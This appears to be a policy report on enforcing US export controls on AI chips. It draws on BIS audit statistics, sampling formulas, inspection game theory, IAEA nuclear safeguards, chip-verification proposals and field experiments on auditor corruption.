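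End-use checks cover very few exports to China. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, counted 642 approved post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. There were about 9.3 million exports in that time, so BIS selected roughly one in 14,600. The inspector general's description of this as "less than 1 percent" is accurate but suggests much wider coverage.

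BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 checks. It left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year, and as a result failed to open five investigative leads. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors, because BIS's case system doesn't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, saying that end-use checks are only one part of that enforcement.

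BIS also objects to comparisons with total exports, most of which are outside its authority or, like farm goods, pose little risk. The objection is fair, and even stronger for AI chips. BIS's totals do not separate chips from other goods, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share of chip shipments it checks. The number of sites would be a better measure, because one visit can cover many deliveries. Super Micro's auditors counted 2,107 machines in three warehouses, and Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill about 17,000 eight-chip servers in a limited number of data centres.

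At the 2025 pace, 40 more officers could make about 5,400 extra visits a year, so BIS could probably visit every large site that holds restricted chips. It would be much harder to give officers enough time at each site, and enough outside information, to catch a company that had prepared for the visit.

### What a favourable result is worth

A favourable rating certifies full compliance with the rules, but a visit usually can't establish that. Counting servers doesn't show who owns the company or who rents the machines from abroad, and whether the arrangement is legal can depend on those facts.

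Advance notice further weakens the rating. Prosecutors allege that Sun and a broker were preparing dummy servers the day before the December 2025 inspection, so the buyer apparently knew that the officer was coming. Notice also lets a company with several sites move working machines to the one being inspected. Even if no one deceives them, officers can miss most of a company's chips by visiting the wrong site. The officials who checked Megaspeed in June 2025 may have been in Singapore, while most of its chips were in Malaysia. If an officer reads only the labels, dummy servers with the right labels could pass.

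A favourable result from such a visit may only slightly reduce the estimated risk of diversion. In an example with invented numbers, investigators see a 20% chance that a buyer is diverting servers. An announced visit would give a favourable result to 95% of honest buyers and 70% of diverting ones, so the chance of diversion after a favourable result is still about 16%. If the officer instead visits every site and tests machines chosen on the spot, so that only 10% of diverting buyers pass, a favourable result lowers the chance to less than 3%. The file should record what the officer did, because the rating would be the same in both cases.

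### Why the unfavourable rate is not the diversion rate

BIS's summary of its 2025 checks does not give the share rated unfavourable. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) describes a new law that requires yearly reports to congressional committees on end-use checks, so better figures may follow. The inspector general's most recent published breakdown covers the checks related to Russia and Belarus.

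| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 544 (80.5%) |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 38 (5.6%) |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 (13.9%) |
| Total | 174 | 502 | 676 |

BIS told the inspector general that almost 20% of these checks were "non-favorable", and presented this as a sign that the checks work. The figure is correct, but more than two-thirds of the non-favorable checks were ones that officers could not complete. Officers found signs of a violation in only 5.6% of all checks.

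Neither percentage measures how common diversion is, because an unfavourable result can come from another kind of breach and a favourable one from a successful deception. The bigger difficulty is how officers choose which buyers to visit. Suppose they visit 100 buyers, 20 of whom are diverting goods, and expose five. The unfavourable rate is 5%. If the officers picked the 100 at random, about 20% of all buyers are diverting, but if they picked the 100 most suspicious out of 1,000 and the rest are honest, only 2% are. BIS tries to pick risky shipments, but its specialists did so in different ways and kept no records of their analysis, so a statistician could not correct for the selection afterwards.

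The same caution applies to comparisons between programmes. The State Department checks arms exports through Blue Lantern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that less than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable. Even if that rate is several times higher than 5.6%, it doesn't prove that arms buyers are less honest than electronics buyers or that the State Department has better inspectors, because the programmes cover different goods and choose their cases differently.

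### Licences for five more countries

Until November 2026, a seller could usually ship AI chips to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent without applying to BIS for a licence. Without an application, nothing triggered a pre-licence check, and an officer who visited later might find that the servers had already been moved.

The rule BIS announced on 16 November changed this by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also covers related software and technology, and that some shipments already on their way get a 30-day grace period. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

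The exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent spares American cloud companies, which US authorities can investigate and punish more easily. But a buyer with an American address can still be dishonest, as the allegations about the property firm in the Tampa case illustrate. The exemption's reliability depends on the evidence of who really controls the buyer, which the seller reports.

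The rule's summary does not list specific documents that applicants from the five countries must provide, but the related restriction on remote access does require chip exporters and data centres to investigate direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. BIS can also ask any licence applicant for more information and attach conditions to its approval, so it could demand the address of every site, an electricity contract, the names of large tenants and consent to later inspections. BIS can withhold the licence if the applicant refuses, whereas an officer who wants these things after delivery has to rely on the buyer's goodwill or the threat of a listing.

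Another advantage of licensing is the time it takes. Megaspeed's rush of purchases in spring 2025 lasted about six weeks, and Company-1's alleged rush of shipments to China lasted about three. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, so a review of average length would have outlasted both rushes and given officials a chance to ask why the buyers were in a hurry.

An honest buyer loses revenue during the same 62 days, because a data centre without chips earns nothing. The wait could grow. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, and a trade lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) called the agency "chronically understaffed". Some buyers may turn to suppliers outside US control.

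A front company can deceive a licensing officer as well as a seller. Company-1 allegedly had false leases and end-user records that matched the seller's file. A licensing officer who received those papers would have had no more reason to doubt them than Super Micro's staff did, and perhaps less, because the staff knew how fast the orders were growing. BIS made only 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 565 applications it handled that calendar year, so nearly all applications are reviewed without a visit.

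Licensing is still worthwhile for very large orders, where a delay of a few weeks does less harm than the loss of a thousand servers. It would be most useful if BIS confirmed the power supply with the electricity company and sent an officer to visit the empty data centre before the servers shipped. BIS could do this for the biggest buyers, but not for every small order. If BIS only collects more certificates from the buyer, the new requirement will mostly slow down honest companies.

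Smugglers can also change their routes. The servers in the Taiwanese case were allegedly bought for a site in Taiwan, and some went through Japan. Neither place is among the five countries. BIS has warned that governments that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. A reluctant government might admit inspectors to avoid these penalties, but a friendly one might become less willing to help. Singapore, whose police accompanied BIS to Megaspeed, was reviewing the new requirements the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

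## Inspection mathematics and nuclear safeguards

An officer with two days in a warehouse can't switch on every server, but may not need to. If the officer picks servers at random and uses a test that fake ones fail, a small sample will usually expose a large fraud. Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades and have also learned how a determined cheat can evade it.

### The chance of catching a fake

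Suppose a buyer should have N servers but D of them are false, meaning that a dummy or some other machine is standing in for one that has gone. An auditor picks a server at random and tests it. The chance that it is false is D/N. If the test recognises a false server with probability s, the chance that this one check exposes the fraud is sD/N, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − sD/N. Multiplying that last figure by itself n times gives the chance that all n checks miss. The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one sign of diversion, is the remainder:

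detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − sD/N)^n

This is approximate because the formula allows for testing the same server twice. An auditor who never does so has a slightly better chance.

Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1, and press reports put the number of dummy servers there in the hundreds. If 211 of the recorded servers, or one in ten, had been dummies, the auditors' chances would have been as follows.

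| Chance that the test recognises a fake (s) | 10 servers tested | 30 tested | 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 96% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A larger sample can make up for a weak test only if the test has some chance of detecting a dummy. Counting boxes has s = 0, as does reading labels that someone has moved onto the dummies, so checking all 2,107 boxes in either way would expose no dummies. Switching a machine on has an s close to 1 against dummies that don't work. If there had been 500 such dummies, switching on ten randomly chosen machines would have had a 93% chance of exposing at least one.

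The sample doesn't need to grow with the stock. Megaspeed's imports would fill about 17,000 servers, and testing 30 at random would still give a 96% chance of catching a fraud that involved a tenth of them. The extra cost is travel, since the 30 servers could be spread over many sites.

### Where the formula fails

The auditor has to choose the sample. A company with 211 dummy servers still has 1,896 real ones, and if its staff lead the auditor to 30 of those, the chance of detection is zero however good the test is. It is safer for the auditor to draw 30 serial numbers at random from the seller's shipping file and ask to see those machines immediately. As in a reconciliation, the list has to come from outside the company, because a server missing from the list cannot be drawn.

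The draw also loses most of its value if the company learns the result early. A company that knows the night before which 30 machines the officer will check has time to move the stickers, as Sun allegedly did.

Fakes built to one design tend to pass or fail together. In the table, s = 0.5 means that each fake independently has a 50% chance of passing. If there is instead a 50% chance that the shared design beats the test, the auditor will recognise either every fake in the sample or none of them. With a sample of 30 servers, the chance of detection then falls from 79% to 48%, and no sample size can raise it above 50%. Adding a different kind of test helps more than sampling more servers. An auditor could switch some machines on, open others, and request a cryptographic reply from a few. Bribery also defeats every test, because a bribed inspector can recognise a fake and not report it.

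Honest companies have broken servers too. If 1% of genuine machines fail to start on a given day, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. A machine that won't start is therefore a reason to look inside it, but it doesn't prove diversion. The auditor should decide before the visit how to handle such machines, or they will end up relying on the company's explanation.

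### Small diversions need large samples

An auditor usually starts from the other end, by choosing an acceptable risk of missing the diversion and working out how many machines to test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has a simple approximation for this. Each false item escapes a sample of n with probability 1 − n/N, so all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022):

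n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

For 2,107 servers, 211 fakes and a 5% chance of missing every fake, the sample size n is 30. With only 21 fakes, about a tenth as many, n rises nearly tenfold to 281. Any error in the approximation makes the sample larger than necessary. Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the excess is never more than three items in cases relevant to nuclear inspection. The approximation assumes a perfect test, so an auditor with a weaker test will need a larger sample.

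Someone has to decide how small a diversion is worth catching. The IAEA bases this decision on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity of this low-enriched fuel contains 75 kg of uranium-235, so to divert that much, a state would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies. For a 50% chance of catching the diversion, inspectors measure five assemblies.

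Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of AI chips. One candidate is the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, or about 95 eight-chip servers. If 95 of Company-1's 2,107 servers were false, an auditor would have to test 66 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is a lot for one officer but manageable for a small team.

### Inspection as a game

So far we have treated the number of fakes as fixed. But a company decides whether to cheat partly by guessing what the inspector will do, while the inspector guesses what the company will do. Mathematicians call this an inspection game. The survey *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) traces the subject from arms control studies in the 1960s to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

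This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. A company gains 10 if it diverts servers undetected and loses 40 if the government catches it. An inspection costs the government 1 and catches a diversion 80% of the time. A diversion costs the government 30 if undetected and 5 if caught. The table gives the average result for each combination of choices.

| | Company complies | Company diverts |
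|---|---|---|
| Government inspects | Government −1, company 0 | Government −11, company −30 |
| Government stays away | Government 0, company 0 | Government −30, company +10 |

The only stable solution is for both the government and the company to act unpredictably. If the government always inspects, the company complies, and the inspections look like a waste of money. If the government then stops, the company diverts chips, and the government wishes it had inspected.

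Suppose the government inspects with probability p. The company's expected payoff is −30p + 10(1 − p) if it diverts chips and 0 if it complies. These are equal when p = 25%, so the company does better to divert below that and to comply above it. If the company diverts with probability r, the government's expected loss is 1 + 10r if it inspects and 30r if it doesn't, and these are equal when r = 5%. When p = 25% and r = 5%, neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

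When the company's penalty doubles to 80, the government cuts its inspection rate to about 14%. The less frequent inspections offset the harsher penalty, so the company still diverts 5% of the time. In this model, tougher penalties therefore save inspectors' time but don't reduce diversion.

The government can do better than the equilibrium by publicly committing to an inspection rate. If it announces that it will inspect 26% of companies at random, and everyone believes it, diverting has a negative expected return and a company that cares only about money will comply. The government then spends an average of 0.26 per company, compared with an expected loss of 1.5 at the equilibrium. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calls this inspector leadership. The promise is hard to keep, because an agency that has found nothing for three years will come under pressure to cut its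 budget. Fixing the rate in law and letting an outsider watch the draw would help.

Inspections also have to stay unpredictable over time. In a classic version of the game, an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain, but after the last one it no longer risks being caught. An agency with an annual inspection target should therefore not let companies work out when it has met that target.

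Avenhaus cites a 1997 complaint by Munich's treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost, although in the model fines should just cover the cost. Avenhaus suggests this is partly because habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before they can check tickets. A chip buyer who knows the date of an inspection in advance has the same advantage.

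### What it takes to deter a company

Avenhaus's model of arms control gives a general condition for deterrence. If d is the gain from an undetected violation and b is the loss from a detected one, cheating doesn't pay when

detection probability > d / (b + d)

If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough. If they are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%. If the penalty is only a tenth of the gain, it has to exceed 91%.

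The probability in this formula is the chance that the whole inspection system detects a diversion. If officials visit one buyer in four and a visit catches 79% of diversions, that chance is about 20%. Raising the detection rate per visit from 79% to 96% increases it only to 24%, while visiting twice as many buyers increases it to 40%. At 20%, the penalty must be at least four times the gain to deter diversion, and past penalties have sometimes been much smaller. Super Micro paid about $455,000 over its illegal exports to Iran. A company that expected to make $10 million from a similar scheme and to pay $455,000 if caught would go ahead unless the chance of detection was above about 96%.

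Front companies are harder to deter than established ones. An established server maker can lose its reputation, its suppliers and its export privileges, so b is large. A front company has little to lose, so penalties have to reach the people behind it. If the courts can't reach those people, only an inspection before the servers leave will help much.

The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker that weighs costs. In the ZTE and Cadence cases, some of the people involved may have cared more about sales commissions or loyalty to colleagues. The IAEA describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. The formula is more useful for spotting penalties that are plainly too low than for predicting what a particular company will do.

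### How nuclear inspectors plan for cheating

The IAEA's safeguards system has to cope with an audited party that owns the plant, keeps the records and may command an army. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might hide a diversion, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, tampering with cameras or obstructing inspectors. Several of these closely resemble what prosecutors allege about Company-1.

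Safeguards start with accounting. A plant's operator reconciles its nuclear material in the same way as in the reconciliation of Megaspeed's chips, and any gap is called "material unaccounted for". Some gap is normal in a plant that handles powders or liquids, because no measurement is exact, but it should be zero where all the material comes in separate items, as in most reactors. The IAEA checks the operator's books and also matches each shipment reported by one plant or state with the receipt reported by another, so a cheat would have to falsify records at both ends.

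Inspectors then measure a random sample of items, using three kinds of test of increasing precision. The coarsest checks for a "gross defect", where all or most of an item's material is missing, and a quick radiation reading may be enough. Detecting a "partial defect", where some of the material is missing, requires a measurement accurate to within about 10%. Detecting a "bias defect", where only a small fraction is missing, requires laboratory analysis of a small sample of the material. In one of Geist's examples, with 200 items of about 5 kg each, inspectors do six coarse tests, three finer ones and one laboratory analysis for a 50% chance of detection.

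A chip auditor could copy this design. A dummy server is a gross defect, which the auditor should be able to detect by switching it on. A server that starts normally but is missing some of its eight chips is a partial defect, and to detect it the auditor would have to query each chip or open the case. The auditor could switch on many servers and check the individual chips in a few.

**Seals and cameras.** Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they leave their own equipment behind. A simple seal is a wire loop through a closed lid, with a numbered body whose unique markings make it hard to swap. A more advanced seal sends a signal through a fibre-optic loop and records every opening and closing. Cameras and radiation sensors monitor the places where material could leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, gives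 the worldwide total as over 1,400 cameras and 400 sensors. The devices encrypt and authenticate their data, and the IAEA has them tested for weaknesses, sometimes by outside experts.

If a seal is intact, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement and spend their time elsewhere. They can also seal material they haven't had time to measure, which would be useful in a chip warehouse. An officer who had tested 30 servers on Monday could seal the other 2,077 overnight, so that nobody could work on them before Tuesday. Seals also break by accident, so when inspectors find a broken one, they have to measure the contents again to learn whether anything was stolen.

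The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week elsewhere. It can also make some inspections without notice. At fuel factories it combines random visits with "mailbox declarations", in which the operator files its stock and production figures almost as they arise. The operator doesn't know whether an inspector will come, so it can't adjust the figures to suit a visit. Inspectors can also visit several plants at the same time to catch operators borrowing material from one plant to hide a shortage at another. A chip buyer with several data centres could move chips between them in the same way.

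### What Iraq revealed about declared sites

All of this works on places that the state has declared. Iraq had accepted safeguards, and before 1991 inspectors concentrated on its declared material and facilities. They failed to detect its secret nuclear weapons programme. The world learned the extent of the programme after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when inspectors had much wider powers.

The inspectors had a respectable n and a good s in the sampling formula, but N did not include the hidden material, so more tests at the declared sites would have made no difference. A state's declaration can be correct, in that everything on it is true, and still be far from complete.

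The IAEA started a reform programme in 1993, and its member states approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must report much more, including nuclear research, uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access" to places beyond the usual inspection points, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces with clean cloths and analyse the dust for traces of past work. Since the early 2000s the IAEA has also planned inspections around each state's whole nuclear industry, looking for plausible routes to a weapon instead of checking a fixed list of plants.

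The protocol makes hidden sites harder to conceal, but it doesn't give inspectors unrestricted access. It binds only states that adopt it, and inspectors may not use complementary access to check every declaration systematically. A state that can't provide access to certain places need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in other ways.

Chip inspectors who visit only the data centres on a company's own list would likewise miss chips held elsewhere, so a census of Megaspeed's chips would have to start from records from outside the company.

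### Chips compared with nuclear material

| Feature | Nuclear material | AI chips | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Often powder, liquid or gas, with measurement error | Separate items with serial numbers | Chips |
| Sign of presence | Radiation, day and night | An electronic reply, but only with the power on | Nuclear material |
| Traces after removal | Particles that a cloth can pick up | No residue; perhaps logs and electricity bills | Nuclear material |
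| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium | No agreed figure; thousands of chips for the largest models | Chips |
| Producers | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, some run by the state under inspection | A small number of advanced factories | Chips |
| Holders | States bound by treaty, and their licensed operators | Private companies, including resellers and cloud firms | Nuclear material |
| Misuse without moving anything | Possible, for example by making plutonium secretly in a declared reactor | Easy, because a forbidden user can log in from abroad | Nuclear material |

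Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Counting them involves no measurement error, so an auditor can treat a missing server as missing until someone explains it. A state needs only a few kilograms of plutonium to build a bomb, but a company needs thousands of chips to train a leading AI model, and small samples are better at catching large diversions.

Chip inspectors have less time to catch a diversion than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA plans its visits partly around how long a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a weapon, which is about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A diverted AI server needs no conversion and can be used as soon as someone plugs it in. Company-1's alleged rush of shipments lasted about three weeks, so even a perfect annual inspection might have come long after most of the damage was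 done.

The most important difference is probably legal. IAEA inspectors enter a country under an agreement with its government, but BIS officers have nothing like the Additional Protocol to rely on when a company or host government turns them away.

### Proposals for inspecting chips

The most detailed early proposal to adapt these ideas was Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It aimed to enforce rules on training large models, not export controls. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, confirming each one's serial number, reading its stored fingerprints and looking for signs of tampering. Confirming the serial number would also show that the owner hadn't secretly sold the chip.

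Shavit's formula is similar to the one above, but it replaces D/N with the share of an owner's chips that a forbidden training run would need, and s with the chance that a chip used in the run has recorded a fingerprint. Large runs are again much easier to catch. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but only 60 for the same chance of catching a run about 400 times larger.

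Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips and training runs of 10^25 operations or more. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 people if each examined 1,000. The IAEA had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. The estimate grows in proportion to the number of chips. It also depends on a directory of every chip's owner and on chips having record-keeping features.

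Proposals from 2025 borrowed more from arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year. It also suggests joint monitoring of data-centre fences and gates within two years, modelled on START, a treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Under the 2025 treaty proposal, if officials can't tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. The proposal notes that the US already stations two resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants.

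Assessments of whether physical inspection is ready depend on the kind of inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but also cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider the most demanding form of audit not yet feasible. That form includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of samples and continuous monitoring to detect active deception. Their assessment is the relevant one for a complicit company, because Company-1 allegedly staged an ordinary visit.

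Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, apply these ideas to export controls. They propose that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample, test that equipment works, check labels for tampering, and compare the people they meet with credentials the company submitted earlier. The credential check would have made it harder for Sun to pose as "Michael" from the law firm, unless Company-1 had put the false name on the list.

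The procedure requires the company to upload its stock list, rack map and staff names before the inspection. If officials ask for these a week ahead, they reveal that an inspection is coming, which could undermine the rest of the procedure. Officials could avoid this by adapting the IAEA's mailbox method and having companies file the same documents every month, whether or not an inspection is planned. BIS already requires stock records and half-yearly reports from data centres in one of its approval schemes, so monthly filing would extend an existing duty.

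Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and send it back. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, a request for 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. The company could not choose which chips to send or stage a warehouse to mislead inspectors.

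A returned chip is good evidence that the company still controls it, but weaker evidence of where it was. Flights between southern China and Malaysia take a few hours, so a 48-hour deadline leaves doubt about its location. Requiring a major courier, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would reduce that doubt but not remove it. Embassy staff would also need to recognise swapped serial numbers and replicas, so the check still depends on s.

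They also consider fixed cameras like the IAEA's. Each would be in view of at least one other and have a cryptographic identity, so that an inspector can tell which device sent the pictures. They rate video as less effective than a visit, partly because software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time. Cameras of the IAEA's standard are not sold commercially. An ordinary camera that the data centre's own staff install and maintain would not be under the inspector's control, which is the main strength of the nuclear version.

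### Cost, secrecy and consent

If a skilled officer takes half an hour to test one server, testing 30 takes 15 hours, or a day for two officers. Testing a sample of 281 would take the same two officers almost nine days. At BIS's present pace of checks, 30 servers is near the limit of what its officers could test, and only at selected sites.

Return requests shift part of the burden to the chips' owner. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. One US supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. A single request for 30 would be more than three times that, so the claim holds only if BIS requests far fewer from each owner or spreads the returns over several years. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending replacements from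 a reserve and starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Secrecy is a fair concern for a data centre that holds its customers' data and AI models. Shavit proposes removing the storage drives and taking the server to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the building. The Additional Protocol has a similar compromise called managed access, which lets a state protect information such as commercial secrets as long as the IAEA can still do what it needs to give credible assurance. Secrecy is a weak objection to a check of existence or identity, because reading a serial number reveals nothing about a customer's work. It is a much stronger objection to a check of use, because inspectors would need account details and logs.

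Consent is the hardest of the three. Shavit calls the scheme "fundamentally non-coercive" and compares a refusal to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, which would itself suggest guilt. That inference is reasonable once a company has agreed to the rules, but less fair to a Malaysian data centre that bought its servers before anyone mentioned return requests, or to one whose government forbids it to hand equipment to a foreign embassy. BIS could make inspection a condition of new licences, but a buyer that already has all the chips it wants may not care about losing future supplies.

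## Auditor independence and insider reports: experiments and fraud data

A well-designed sample doesn't help if the inspector takes a bribe. Economists have worked out how much an auditor must gain from honesty to turn down a bribe, and researchers have tested some remedies for bribery on real auditors in India and Indonesia. Colleagues, customers and suppliers also expose many frauds.

### The price of an auditor

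Jean Tirole set out the standard economic model of a corruptible auditor in 1986. A government wants the truth, a company may be hiding something, and an auditor stands between them. If the auditor learns something that would cost the company money, the company can pay to keep it quiet. To prevent the deal, the government has to make honesty worth more to the auditor than the company would pay for silence. In a simple form, the auditor reports truthfully if

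R + qF > B

where R is the reward for a true report, F is the penalty for a false one, q is the chance that someone exposes the false report, and B is the most the company would pay. The bribe need not be cash. It could be the promise of next year's audit, or the kind of hospitality that a Super Micro compliance worker allegedly accepted from Company-1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a truthful audit report would cost a company $2 million in fines and cancelled orders. The auditor would get $100,000 for reporting the diversion, and would lose $1.5 million in penalties and future earnings if it filed a false report and someone exposed it. Exposure would also cost the company the same $2 million, so the company will pay the auditor less for silence when exposure is likely.

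| Chance of exposure (q) | Smallest bribe the auditor would take | Most the company would pay | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $175,000 | $1.9 million | Yes |
| 20% | $400,000 | $1.6 million | Yes |
| 60% | $1 million | $800,000 | No |

The deal becomes impossible once q passes about 54%. If the government instead left q at 5%, it would have to raise the reward above $1.8 million to prevent the deal. A reward that large might tempt the auditor to invent a diversion or to threaten an honest company with a false report.

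The sums in chip cases can be much bigger. Taiwanese prosecutors accuse the owner or manager of Flying Tiger, the server trader, of making more than $21.2 million. If the auditor in the example could gain that much by staying silent, they would stay honest only if q exceeded about 93%. Governments are unlikely to outbid such a company with bonuses. They would do better to increase F, which for an individual can include prison, or to collect evidence that the auditor can't alter.

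Adding a second auditor is the most direct way to increase q. In 1993 Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée extended the model to include an internal auditor who may collude with managers and an external auditor who costs more but doesn't collude. The external auditor doesn't have to come every time, because even occasional visits make it riskier for the internal auditor to lie.

A second auditor helps even if some external auditors are corrupt. If 30% of auditors would take a bribe and the government picks two at random, the company can bribe both only about 9% of the time. But if a complicit sales manager picks them, both may be auditors who would take bribes. Prosecutors allege something similar at Super Micro, where they say Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor.

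### Gujarat's pollution audits

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year trial in factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A court there had required highly polluting plants to have yearly audits since 1996. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

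This system's rules included several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

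The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 continued as before. The new rules changed four things:

- **Appointment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
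- **Rechecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- **Accuracy bonuses.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

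The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other plants near the end of the second year to see how honest auditors were under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

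The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, but some false reporting continued. 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at the others, so better auditors in the reformed group can't explain the result. Firms that lied for some clients reported truthfully on others when they had less to gain from lying.

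The reformed group's plants also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator acted most harshly against the worst polluters. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants just over it. The size of the average fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group.

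Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. One hint is that reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but this comparison was not randomised. The researchers also argue that the rules depend on each other. An auditor whose work isn't rechecked can simply pocket a higher fee, and one chosen by the plant still gains clients by being lenient.

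Assigning auditors did not stop plants from refusing to take part. Each year, about 30% of the plants under the reform filed no audit, a share similar to that in the comparison group. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Roads in Java

The Gujarat trial tried to make auditors honest. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) measured the effect of more frequent audits when the auditors themselves may be corrupt. Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Before construction began, he told officials in randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely come, whereas the usual chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so a dishonest official risked public shame, though rarely prosecution.

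Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and his surveyors checked local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, missing spending was 27.7% without the extra audits and 19.2% with them, even though many people considered the audit agency corrupt.

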